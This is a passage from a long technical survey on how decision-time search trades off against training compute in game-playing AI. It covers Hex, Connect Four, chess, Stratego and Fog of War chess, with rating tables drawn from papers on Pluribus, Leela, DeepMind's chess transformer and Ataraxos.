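Neither the paper nor its supplement compares Pluribus with its own blueprint playing without search. Brown and Sandholm write that measuring the effect of each improvement would have been too expensive, given the role of luck and the cost of matches against humans. They estimate that stopping the search early reduced the computation and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000. This is the difference between two ways of searching, and is separate from Brown's claim about a 100,000-fold larger model.

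A chart reproduced in Zhuanzhi's *1小时赢1000美元的AI赌神是怎样炼成的* shows how the blueprint improved during training, but it compares the blueprint with its own final version. In online answers that gwern quotes, Brown said that a strong six-player program would probably have been infeasible without search. This is an informed judgment rather than a measurement, though the coarseness of the blueprint makes it plausible.

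Copies of Pluribus with and without search could have played each other, so the test would not have required humans. If luck affected those games as much as it did the main match, 62,500 hands would have reduced the standard error to 10 mbb. Pluribus averaged 20 seconds per hand against copies of itself, so this would have taken about two weeks on one 28-core machine, which is fewer core-hours than training the blueprint took. The result might still have exaggerated the value of search, because Brown and Sandholm limited the blueprint's size to fit the memory of the machine that played the matches. A blueprint designed to play alone could have been much more detailed.

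## Hex: trading training for search

Brown's factor of 100,000 depends on guesses about models that nobody trained. Andy Jones trained models to play the board game Hex on a wide range of budgets, then varied how much they searched. Jones's paper, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), contains the most direct measurement of how much training a given amount of search can replace.

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Each player tries to connect their own two opposite sides of the board with an unbroken chain of stones. One always succeeds, so there are no draws.

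Hex has the same rules on a board of any size, so researchers can make the game harder in small steps. Perfect play is known for boards up to 9 by 9, so ratings on those boards have a known maximum, unlike in chess and Go, where nobody knows how far the best programs are from perfect play.

### The experiment

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 and saved 2,800 snapshots. Each snapshot is a fixed set of weights with a known amount of training compute. At test time, Jones varied the size of the search tree from 1 to 512 nodes, where each node is a position that the network has evaluated. A tree with one node contains only the current position, so the agent plays using only its policy.

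The best agents gained about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training computation, until they came close to perfect play. This equals about 150 points per doubling, so an agent with twice its opponent's training should win about 70% of their games. On larger boards, the same amount of training produced weaker play, and the decline was regular enough to predict from smaller boards.

Jones compares this with a toy game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent holds two thirds of the numbers, so it wins two thirds of the time. Ten times as many draws give odds of ten to one, or 400 Elo points. Training in Hex gained slightly more than this from ten times the computation. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, uses the same 400 points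 as a reference for the gain expected from independent repeated attempts at a task.

### Moving along a line of equal strength

Jones also looked for combinations of training and search that produced equally strong agents. With ten times more training, an agent needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well, down to a minimum of a single node.

For example, suppose an agent's training used 1 billion network evaluations and it searches 512 nodes per move. The table lists other combinations of training and search that would give the same playing strength, assuming every evaluation takes the same amount of compute. The last column gives the number of moves the agent must play before the evaluations saved in search equal those added in training since the previous row.

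| Training (network evaluations) | Nodes searched per move | Moves needed to repay the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 512 | |
| 10 billion | 34 | 19 million |
| 100 billion | 2.3 | 2.8 billion |
| 200 billion | 1 | 80 billion |

The first step takes 9 billion evaluations and saves 478 per move, which is worthwhile for a program that plays millions of games. The second takes ten times as many and saves only 32 per move. At one node there is no search left to remove, so the only possible benefit of further training is a stronger agent.

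At this rate, the largest search in the experiment, 512 nodes, had a training-equivalent factor of about 200. If the same rate held in Go, AlphaGo Zero's roughly 20,000 simulations per move would be equivalent to about 4,500 times more training, and a factor of 100,000 would take about 760,000 simulations. Nobody has tested whether the rate carries over to Go or continues beyond 512 nodes. In Hex, ten times more search replaced about seven times more training. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives a range of 3 to 10 times for AI models, based partly on Jones's result.

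### One position or all of them

According to Jones, search can replace training because it has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve the network's choices in every position it might meet. The multipliers, ten for training and fifteen for search, therefore apply to very different amounts. In the example, an agent that searches 34 nodes per move could match ten times more training by searching 512 nodes. That would require 478 extra evaluations for that move, while the training would have required 9 billion.

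Neumann and Gros (2024) add a detail to this explanation in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*. They ranked Connect Four positions by how often they occurred in AlphaZero's games. Frequency was roughly inversely proportional to rank, so a few positions came up very often and a huge number came up only rarely. The networks' value estimates were most accurate for the common positions and got worse as positions became rarer.

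The rare positions were the easiest for a conventional solver, because they tend to come late in the game, when few continuations remain. The time the solver needed fell exponentially with rank. In Connect Four, the network is therefore least reliable in the positions where looking ahead takes the least computation. This may partly explain why a little search can replace so much training, although Neumann and Gros did not vary the amount of search to test it.

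### Where the gains from search level off

For each Hex snapshot, strength followed an S-curve as the search tree grew. The first few nodes helped little, a middle range helped a lot, and further nodes added less and less. KataGo's gains in Go also started slowly.

A tree of 512 nodes is small even for Hex, where an empty 9 by 9 board allows 6,480 sequences of two moves, so the search depends heavily on the network's guidance. Searching more nodes can correct some of the network's mistakes, but even a fairly large search won't correct a mistake that persists many moves ahead.

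For a single network, more search therefore cannot make up for less training indefinitely. Once its curve flattens, another fifteenfold increase in search will not match a network with ten times the training. The ten-for-fifteen rate describes the best snapshots for each combination of training and search, which are different networks at different points on the line.

An agent that already plays perfectly on a small board gains nothing from search, however large the tree. The same search can therefore add several hundred Elo points on one board and nothing on another, depending on how many mistakes the policy still makes.

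Chess shows a similar flattening well below perfect play. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained an AlphaZero-style network with 6.3 million parameters for two and a half days on eight graphics cards. The final network played 100-game matches against versions of Stockfish with limited search.

| Searches per move | Elo | Gain over the previous row | Gain per doubling of search |
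|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 | |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 41 |

Search added 1,593 points in total, half of them from the first 100 searches. Each rating has an error of about 50 points, and the early ones also depend on the opponent. Against a weaker version of Stockfish, the network with 100 searches was rated 2,328. The two largest searches examined several lines in parallel to save time, which probably lowered their ratings by a few points. Neither the uncertainty in the ratings nor the effect of parallel search is large enough to explain why the gain per doubling fell by more than two thirds.

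The search algorithm matters too. In Alsakka's chess experiments, a fixed-depth search levelled off at about 2,550, while MCTS with the same network reached 2,749 with 800 simulations. Alsakka's explanation is that averaging cancels out errors in the value estimates, which is also the explanation Silver and colleagues gave for AlphaZero.

### How fast training improves play in other games

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) looked for a similar relationship between training and strength in Connect Four and Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players rotate part of the board after each move. They trained AlphaZero networks of many sizes, repeated each training run six times, and rated more than 2,000 agents. Every agent searched with 300 simulations per move.

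They express the result as a power law. If two agents used training computation C₁ and C₂, the first agent's expected score is

1 / (1 + (C₂/C₁)^α).

The exponent α is the Elo gain per tenfold increase, divided by 400. It was 0.55 in both games, compared with about 1.3 for Jones's Hex data. An agent with twice its opponent's training should therefore score 59% in Connect Four and 71% in Hex. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference, but suggested that it may come from the games or from the networks, because Jones made networks deeper as well as wider and they changed only the width of their own.

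Agents without search can show the same kind of regularity. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents to play two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax. To compute Elo ratings, they gave pairs of agents the same levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. Ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation, and the fitted line held for runs up to 100 times larger.

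| Game | What increased tenfold | Elo gain | Search during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex (Jones) | Training computation | 500 | Yes |
| Connect Four and Pentago (Neumann and Gros) | Training computation | 220 | Yes |
| Connect Four and Pentago (Neumann and Gros) | Network parameters | 350 | Yes |
| Starpilot (Zheng and colleagues) | Training computation | 241 | No |
| Craftax (Zheng and colleagues) | Training computation | 224 | No |

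Brown calculated the factor for Go by assuming a slope of 120 points per doubling. Using the slope from Hex would lower the factor to just under 20,000, while using the slope from Connect Four, about 66 points per doubling, would raise it to 5 billion. A slope measured in one game is therefore a poor basis for calculating the factor in another.

The regular improvement also has limits. In Connect Four, it stopped once the agents were within about 10 Elo points of a perfect solver. In checkers and the African board game Oware, networks improved with size up to a point, then got worse without reaching perfect play. In a later paper, Neumann and Gros link this to these games converging on a small set of endings. Those endings come up so often in training that large networks learn them at the expense of more important early positions.

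Neumann and Gros also calculated the best network size for each amount of training computation. In Connect Four and Pentago, the best size grew about fourfold with every tenfold increase in computation. If this applied to Go and chess, DeepMind could have made AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero stronger with the same training computation by using networks up to 100 times larger. But each evaluation would then take longer, so a program with a fixed time per move could search less.

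### The same trade in Connect Four and chess

Neumann and Gros tested that compromise in Connect Four. They took fully trained networks of different sizes and gave each the same amount of computation per move, so a network that needed ten times as much computation per simulation got a tenth of the simulations. Up to a certain size, larger networks beat smaller ones, even though the smaller ones searched more. The largest networks lost this advantage because they could run few simulations. When every player had more computation, the advantage extended to larger networks. The best use of a fixed amount of computation per move is therefore to split it between network size and search.

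Braun measured a related trade-off in chess by training small networks to imitate a larger one. A network 13.2 times smaller than its teacher was 291 Elo points weaker when both used 64 searches per move. It matched the 64-search teacher when it used 850 searches, about 13 times as many, which required the same amount of neural-network arithmetic. But the small network ran less than three times as fast as the teacher, so in equal time it completed only 186 searches and was still 166 points weaker.

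Search became a less efficient substitute for training at higher levels of play. Another small network, 13.4 times smaller than Braun's final one, scored 73% with 100,000 searches against a version of Stockfish. The full network scored 67% against the same version with 1,000. Interpolating between the small network's ratings suggests that it needed about 50 times as much search to match the full network, though the matches were so short that this figure could be off by a factor of two or three. In a separate test, Braun found that deeper search increased the better network's lead instead of making up for the weaker network's errors.

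Both tests traded search against network size, while Jones traded it against training computation. Alsakka gained about 90 points from eight times more training data, and each doubling of search beyond 800 simulations added about 55. By this rough comparison, ten times more data would replace only about 3.5 times more search, much less than the fifteen times in Hex, though the large rating errors make this figure uncertain.

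Sometimes training the same network for longer cannot replace search. Late in Braun's training run, the network had almost stopped improving. Between two checkpoints, it gained 16 points at 64 searches per move and nothing at 400, while raising the search from 64 to 400 added about 380 points to the earlier checkpoint. Measured against further training, that search would have an almost unlimited training-equivalent factor. A larger network or a different training method might have matched it with a modest amount of compute, and Braun lists both among the most promising next steps. Jones's ten-for-fifteen rate avoids this problem because it compares the best of many networks at each budget.

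## Chess: strong networks that play without search

In Hex, Jones replaced search with more training in small steps. Several chess teams have replaced almost all of the search, training networks that choose a move from a single evaluation or from one evaluation per legal move. These networks beat nearly all humans at fast chess, which makes them the main counterexample to the idea that strong play needs search at decision time. The same kind of network still gains hundreds of rating points when search is added.

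### A network trained on Stockfish's judgements

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a search-based engine's ability a single network could learn. They took 10 million games from the chess site Lichess and had the engine Stockfish 16 estimate the winning chances of every legal move in every position, at 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion examples and would have taken 8,864 days without parallel computing. They trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict Stockfish's estimates. The largest had 270 million parameters.

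To play, the network scores each legal move, usually about 30, and picks the one with the highest predicted winning chance. It cannot rely on memorised positions, because almost every game soon reaches a new one. Only 1.33% of the 10,000 test puzzles started from a position in the training data.

The comparison included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. The "value network" version of each evaluates the position after every legal move and chooses the move with the best evaluation, so it searches one move ahead.

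| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | None | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million | None | 2,259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million | None | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network | None | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network | One move | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero with MCTS | 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
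| Leela, policy network | None | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network | One move | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with MCTS | 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the training data | 50 ms per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

The largest transformer rated 522 points above AlphaZero's policy network and 171 below AlphaZero with 400 simulations, though AlphaZero searched far more than that in its famous matches. In the same table, going from the policy network alone to 400 simulations, with the weights fixed, added 693 points for AlphaZero and 566 for Leela. Searching one move ahead accounted for 215 and 126 of those points, respectively.

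The transformer remained 412 points weaker than the version of Stockfish used to train it. Increasing its size from 9 to 136 million parameters added about 60 points per doubling, and doubling it again to 270 million added about 40. At those rates, the network would have to be roughly 120 to 1,200 times larger to close the gap through size alone. This is a loose extrapolation, and Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether further scaling would close the gap at all.

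The program also used Stockfish's search in some overwhelmingly winning positions. In such positions, the network gave many moves nearly the same top score and sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. When the top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, the program played Stockfish's choice among them.

### Why people and programs rate it differently

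On Lichess, the largest transformer reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against humans but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations. Humans tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and benefit if the network fails to complete the win. Most humans on Lichess rarely play programs, so the two groups' ratings may not be on the same scale. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may exploit more reliably than humans do.

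Much of the gap is probably due to the difference in rating scales. Stockfish with 1.5 seconds per position was rated only 2,940 against programs on Lichess, although recent versions are rated above 3,600 on lists of engine ratings. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) rated the same transformer at 2,926 in a separate tournament whose ratings were tied to such a list. The transformer's opponents there were also programs, so playing against programs does not by itself produce a low rating.

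Ruoss and colleagues described the network's play against humans as grandmaster level because of its 2,895 rating. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the term "grandmaster" because online ratings run well above ratings from in-person play and nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls. Slower games would favour the humans, because they could use the extra time to calculate and a network that evaluates each move once could not.

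Unfamiliar positions are another possible weakness. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes the transformer as falling close to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. The tournament by Schultz and colleagues suggests a much smaller decline. The transformer rated 145 points above a mid-strength setting of Stockfish in ordinary chess and 67 points above it in Chess960.

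### Leela with one evaluation per move

Leela's developers have improved their networks' play without search mainly by changing the architecture. AlphaZero used a convolutional network, in which information moves between neighbouring squares one step at a time. It therefore needs at least seven steps to travel from one corner of the board to the opposite corner, which a bishop can reach in one move. A transformer can connect any two squares directly, and Leela's versions also learn which squares affect each other in chess.

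The Leela team's *Transformer Progress* (Lc0, 2024) reports that the policy of its BT4 transformer was 270 Elo points stronger than that of its best convolutional network. BT4 had slightly fewer parameters and needed about 40% less computation per position. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) compares related networks with DeepMind's. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent ratings, for Leela-CF, a network the same size as BT4. The last two papers both set the rating of DeepMind's 270-million-parameter transformer at 2,299, so their results are roughly comparable.

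| Network | Parameters | How it chooses | Rating | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF-6M (2024) | 6 million | Policy | 2,105 | 65.3% | 0.2 billion |
| CF-240M (2024) | 243 million | Policy | 2,347 | 93.5% | 12.8 billion |
| CF-240M (2024) | 243 million | Best value after one move | 2,385 | 97.6% | 256 billion |
| Leela, convolutional | 195 million | Policy | 2,096 | 82.1% | 12.5 billion |
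| Leela, convolutional | 195 million | Best value after one move | 2,168 | 92.5% | 249 billion |
| Leela-CF (2026) | 191 million | Policy | 2,374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Leela-CF (2026) | 191 million | Best value after one move | 2,466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |
| DeepMind's transformer | 270 million | Best-scoring move | 2,299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |

With a single evaluation per move, Leela-CF rates 75 points above DeepMind's larger transformer and uses about 1/56 of the computation. It is also within 100 points of AlphaZero with 400 simulations, which need over 90 times as much computation as one evaluation of Leela-CF, according to the operation counts in Monroe and Chalmers. Better networks therefore provide most of the strength that a modest search added to AlphaZero.

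Puzzle scores are a poor guide to overall strength. CF-6M solves only 65% of the puzzles, compared with 86% for DeepMind's smallest transformer, but is rated slightly higher. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a Leela network further on puzzles alone, it made the largest tactical gains in their study but lost about 260 Elo points in games.

With full search, Leela is nearly as strong as Stockfish, the best engine in the world. BT4 scored 43 out of 100 against Stockfish in the final of the 2024 Top Chess Engine Championship, according to Lc0, with 17 wins, 52 draws and 31 losses. Leela has also won shorter events ahead of Stockfish. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes engine-list ratings from April 2026 of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela. The difference between 3,444 and 2,374 does not measure the value of search, because the two numbers come from different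 scales. The 566-point gain from 400 simulations, measured on an earlier Leela network, is the more reliable figure.

Search added about 170 points less to Leela-CF than to the older convolutional network. Leela-CF's policy is 278 points stronger without search, but when Monroe and colleagues gave both networks a full search at equal time, its advantage was only 105 to 112 points in three sets of 2,000 games. Frequent draws may explain part of the drop, since about half of the games were drawn even though they began from unbalanced openings. Another likely reason is that the older network's search was already finding moves that the newer network chooses without search. In Go, by contrast, KataGo's weak and strong networks gained about the same from search.

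### Search that happened during training

These networks play without search, but all of them were trained on data produced by search. DeepMind's transformer learned from Stockfish's searches. Leela-CF learned from games in which an earlier network examined 600 positions per move, and its policy imitates how that search divided those positions among the possible moves. Monroe and colleagues found that networks trained on games from convolutional and transformer versions of Leela were about equally strong. They conclude that the strength of the searching player matters much more than the type of network guiding it.

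The searches are done once, for training, and each later move takes little computation, so the overall saving depends on how much the network plays. Producing the 15.3 billion labels took as much engine time as Stockfish would need to choose about 530 million moves, enough for one side in some 13 million games of 40 moves, and Stockfish would have played those games better. For CF-240M, the training set contained 500 million games of about 200 positions each. With a 600-position search for each move, generating those games took roughly 60 trillion network evaluations. Replacing each search with one evaluation would save that much computation only after about 100 billion moves. In Leela's case the games already existed, which made the trade-off much more favorable.

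Miłosz and colleagues argue that imitating a search is also not the best preparation for playing without one. A move that deserves many visits in a search is not always the best choice for a network that cannot search ahead to check it. Games played with search also lead to different positions from those the network reaches without it. They therefore trained the released Leela network further through self-play without tree search. Its puzzle score rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly. Only this last stage of training was free of search, because the released network had learned by imitating search.

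Despite this objection, these networks show that a system with fixed weights can play very well without searching during play, though not that it could reach this level without ever having used search. For a given set of weights, the gain from turning search on is the same however the weights were produced.

### Lookahead inside a single evaluation

A network that plays without search may still look ahead in its own calculations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested for this in a 15-layer Leela transformer, using about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. The transformer keeps a separate set of internal numbers, or activations, for each square, so the researchers could test what each square contributed to the decision.

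A player might win by moving a knight, letting the opponent capture it, and then mating with a rook. If the network looks ahead, the rook's destination should affect its choice of the knight move. To test this, the researchers made a small change to the position, ran the network on it, and copied the activations for one square into the run on the original position. In the tenth layer, copying the activations for the destination of the player's second move had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. For the most influential of the other squares, the effect was equivalent to a cut from 50% to about 37%.

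They also found a component that often carries information from the destination of that later move back to the destination of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, deleting this one connection, out of about 1.5 million similar ones, had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. A simple predictor using only the network's activations identified the destination of the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

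This is good evidence of lookahead in difficult tactical positions, but because of how the puzzles were chosen, it provides little evidence about ordinary ones. The study also followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found signs that the network considers several lines and uses information from up to seven moves ahead, although this varied greatly between positions. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that the newer BT4 network processes different candidate moves largely in parallel.

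A network can find the right move through internal lookahead and still play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move that the earlier Leela network would have chosen after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the correct move appeared at a middle layer but was not the network's final choice. It was often a sacrifice, which later layers replaced with a safer move. When the researchers shifted the activations away from caution, the network solved 71.7% of a separate set of such puzzles.

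In 97% of such cases, the network's own value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose, so comparing the two resulting positions would have been enough to pick the correct move. Search therefore helps partly by recovering answers that the network has already computed. Lin and colleagues give an example from BT4, which assigned 28.8% to an immediate checkmate and 35.8% to another move. A program that applied the rules one move ahead would have found the mate.

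These findings show that a network playing without search can still look ahead. Unlike a search, which can continue for as long as time allows, the network does the same amount of calculation in every position, however difficult. The measured gain from search is therefore what further lookahead adds to the lookahead already built into the network's layers.

### Search outside the model and search written out by it

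Schultz and colleagues, also at DeepMind, compared two ways of adding adjustable search to a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters. The model has the architecture of Google's Gemini language models, but they trained it only on game records written as text. It writes out the legal moves in a position with an estimated winning chance for each, and it can also write out the position that follows a given move, so it can simulate the game itself.

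In *external search*, a separate program runs MCTS and calls the model to produce and evaluate positions. The table shows ratings within each game's own tournament, where a basic MCTS player with random playouts has a rating of 0.

| Simulations per move | Chess | Chess960 | Connect Four | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,367 | 1,278 | 98 | 713 |
| 100 | 1,435 | 1,377 | 342 | 884 |
| 250 | 1,542 | 1,432 | 428 | 1,002 |
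| 500 | 1,592 | 1,506 | 445 | 1,048 |
| 1,000 | 1,633 | 1,561 | 499 | |
| 2,000 | 1,707 | 1,602 | | |

The largest searches added between 324 and 401 points. The gains in Connect Four and Hex are probably somewhat overstated, because the players without search in those games used a cruder method of reading the model's estimates, which made the chess player 50 points weaker. For Hex, a conventional program also supplied the rules.

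In chess, the first 100 simulations added only 68 points, compared with about 800 for Braun's much weaker network. The model started from a higher level and already scores every legal move before searching, which probably leaves less for a small search to correct. On the engine-list scale, 2,000 simulations raised its rating from 2,923 to 3,209. That comparison ignores time, since the searching versions were too slow for the blitz games the scale is based on.

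In *internal search*, the model writes its own search tree before it names a move, with no outside program controlling the process. The tree lists promising moves, the replies to them and the value of each resulting position. Schultz and colleagues trained the model further on search trees written as text, with values from Stockfish. The prompt sets how many moves to consider and how far ahead to look. In a sample of 5,980 positions, the model wrote a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time.

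Playing strength rose as the model wrote larger trees, up to four moves wide and two levels deep. The weights were the same at every tree size, so the gain came from computation during play. A comparison with the original model would also include the effect of the extra training. In one position, the model first scored a move that did not win highest, then found the only winning move after writing out the three best candidates one step further.

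Both methods depended on strong game engines to label the training data, which Schultz and colleagues list as a limitation. They do not explain how to build a comparable value estimate for general conversation, where no engine can supply the labels.

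## Stratego and Fog of War chess: small and shrinking gains

A chess program always knows the position it is searching from. In the board wargame Stratego and in Fog of War chess, a variant in which each player sees only part of the board, a program has to search without knowing what the opponent's pieces are or where they stand. Two recent programs, Ataraxos and Obscuro, did this well enough to beat the best human players. Search made both stronger, but it helped them far less than it helped the Go programs.

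### Too many possibilities for poker's methods

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Both players see where all the pieces stand, but not the types of the other side's pieces. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players reveal the types and the weaker piece leaves the board. Stratego hides far more information than poker. According to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), Stratego has more than 10^33 possible piece configurations, while a Texas hold'em player can have 1,326 different hands.

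Libratus, DeepStack and Pluribus all computed a strategy for every hand a player might hold, because the right play with one hand depends on what the player would have done with the others. *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (Sokota, Farina and colleagues, 2023) explains that this doesn't scale to larger games because the computation has to cover every situation the public information allows, so each situation gets less computing time as their number grows. A computer that handled a billion cases per second would get through 1,326 poker hands in about a millionth of a second, but 10^33 configurations would take it around 3 × 10^16 years. Farina says in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026) that poker's techniques "definitely could not scale in this setting".

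In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. Usually no more than a million positions fit what a player has seen, few enough for a computer to list. But the player must also consider which positions the opponent thinks possible, including some that the player knows to be false, then what the opponent thinks the player thinks possible, and so on. The methods used in poker need the set of all positions that this chain can reach. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) calculates that this set contains at most 1.6 million combinations of hands in two-player hold'em but can exceed 10^18 positions in Fog of War chess. It gives an example of two positions, each after two moves per side, that look unrelated but are nine steps apart on such a chain.

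### DeepNash: Stratego without search

DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, used no search. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, considered all existing search techniques intractable for the game, so they relied on a network that learned by playing against itself. In games like this, ordinary self-play can cycle through the same strategies, as when a rock-paper-scissors player switches from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. DeepNash's training penalised deviation from a reference policy, which let the learning settle. The resulting policy then became the next reference, and the process repeated.

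In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online games platform, and reached third place in the platform's rankings. Sokota and colleagues doubt that this shows top-level play. Many players had already left Gravon, and those who remained did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for its weaknesses. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it won.

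### One more training step before each move

Ataraxos also learned by self-play, but it searches before every move. It has a *setup network* that arranges the pieces and a *move network* that provides a policy and a value estimate. A third network, the *belief network*, predicts the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces from the information available to Ataraxos. It learned from self-play games, in which those identities are known.

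Following the 2023 paper by Sokota and colleagues, the program treats search as one more training step that changes the policy only for the current decision. It can then ignore situations it could have reached but did not.

Ataraxos first draws possible arrangements of the hidden pieces from the belief network. With 25 legal moves, it would draw about 40 arrangements and try each move in each of them, for 1,000 simulated lines of play, or *rollouts*. After the first move, the move network plays both sides for 39 more moves, and its value estimate scores the resulting position. Averaging the scores for each move a gives its estimated value q(a), on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

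The program does not simply play the move with the highest average. It computes a new policy

π(a) ∝ [e^(q(a)) · ρ(a)^α · p(a)^β]^(1/(α+β)),

where p is the move network's policy and ρ is a reference policy that picks a movable piece at random and then a random move for it. The constants α = 0.002 and β = 0.02 set how strongly the new policy stays close to each of the two. Ataraxos then draws its move at random from the new policy.

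Suppose the move network gives one move a probability of 70% and another 30%, and the reference policy treats them equally. The table shows the new probability of the second move for different rollout results. A difference of 0.02 in value corresponds to one percentage point in expected score.

| Estimated advantage of the second move | Its probability with the normal constants | Its probability with β = 0 |
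|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 50% |
| 0.02 | 53% | 99.995% |
| 0.10 | 98% | almost 100% |

With the normal constants, a small advantage makes a move more likely to be chosen, and a large one makes the choice almost certain. With β = 0, the move network's probabilities have no influence, and an advantage of just one percentage point makes the choice almost certain.

### What search added to Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues rated the move network alone and with several versions of the search. The times are for one Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI.

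| Version | Seconds per move | Elo (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Move network alone | 0.004 | 2,095 (2,091–2,100) |
| Search as used in matches | 1.26 | 2,218 (2,177–2,266) |
| 200 rollouts of 10 moves instead of 1,000 of 40 | 0.26 | 2,169 (2,153–2,186) |
| Beliefs that assume a randomly playing opponent | 1.07 | 2,148 (2,108–2,188) |
| No pull towards the reference policy (α = 0) | 1.26 | 2,174 (2,138–2,215) |
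| Stronger pull towards the move network (β = 0.05) | 1.26 | 2,160 (2,124–2,201) |
| No pull towards the move network (β = 0) | 1.26 | 1,733 (1,701–1,761) |

The full search added 123 points, which corresponds to an expected score of 67% against the network alone. It took about 315 times as long, so the gain was roughly 15 points per doubling of time. The gain looks even smaller relative to the number of network evaluations. A thousand rollouts of 40 moves need about 40,000 evaluations, roughly twice as many as AlphaGo Zero could make in five seconds of search, which added 2,130 points.

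A much smaller search, taking about a fifth of the time, gained 74 of the 123 points. Search added 53 points even with beliefs that assumed a random opponent. The learned beliefs seem to add about another 70, although the confidence intervals overlap slightly.

Without the pull towards the move network, search made Ataraxos 362 points weaker than it was with no search. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then overfits to quirks of the move network that other opponents don't share. In the rollouts, the opponent plays exactly like the move network, so a move can score well just because it exploits one of that network's habits.

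Best responses in rock-paper-scissors carry the same risk. If a network plays rock 34% of the time and paper and scissors 33% each, a search that picks the best-scoring move against it will always play paper, which raises exploitability from 0.01 to 1. A search that stays close to the network would play paper only slightly more often than the network does.

Random error probably adds to the problem. With about 40 rollouts per move, differences of one or two percentage points between moves can easily arise by chance, and the version with β = 0 treats them as nearly certain. The same averages produced the gain of 123 points when they were used more cautiously.

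### Why the measured gain is small

Sokota and colleagues warn that Elo is a flawed measure of skill in Stratego because good players randomise, which can compress the differences between them. Head-to-head results may put player A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C, but A clearly less than 200 above C. A gain of 123 points may therefore reflect a larger improvement in skill in Stratego than in Go. But compression cannot explain why the version with β = 0 lost several hundred points on the same scale.

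The method is also limited because it imitates a single training update. More rollouts can only make the estimates for that update more accurate. Even with unlimited time, Ataraxos would not compute how the opponent should respond to its new policy, or how it should respond in turn. Tree search in Go does not have this limit. Sokota and colleagues suggest that methods like those in Obscuro might remove it from Ataraxos.

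Another likely reason is that the network was already very strong. In a 20-game match, Ataraxos with search beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws. According to AtaraxosAI's archive of the games, *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, Ataraxos played a fixed strategy, and Niemeijer knew this and could look for weaknesses from game to game. Counting each draw as half a win, Ataraxos scored 85%, a lead of about 300 Elo points. If search contributed 123 of those points, the network's expected score without search would still be about 74%. This estimate is rough because 20 games leave a wide margin of error and nobody tested the network alone against Niemeijer in full Stratego.

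Search probably accounts for only part of the improvement since DeepNash, because training also improved greatly. Ataraxos needed about 160 million self-play games instead of 5.5 billion, and its training cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. The two programs never played each other, because DeepMind said that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

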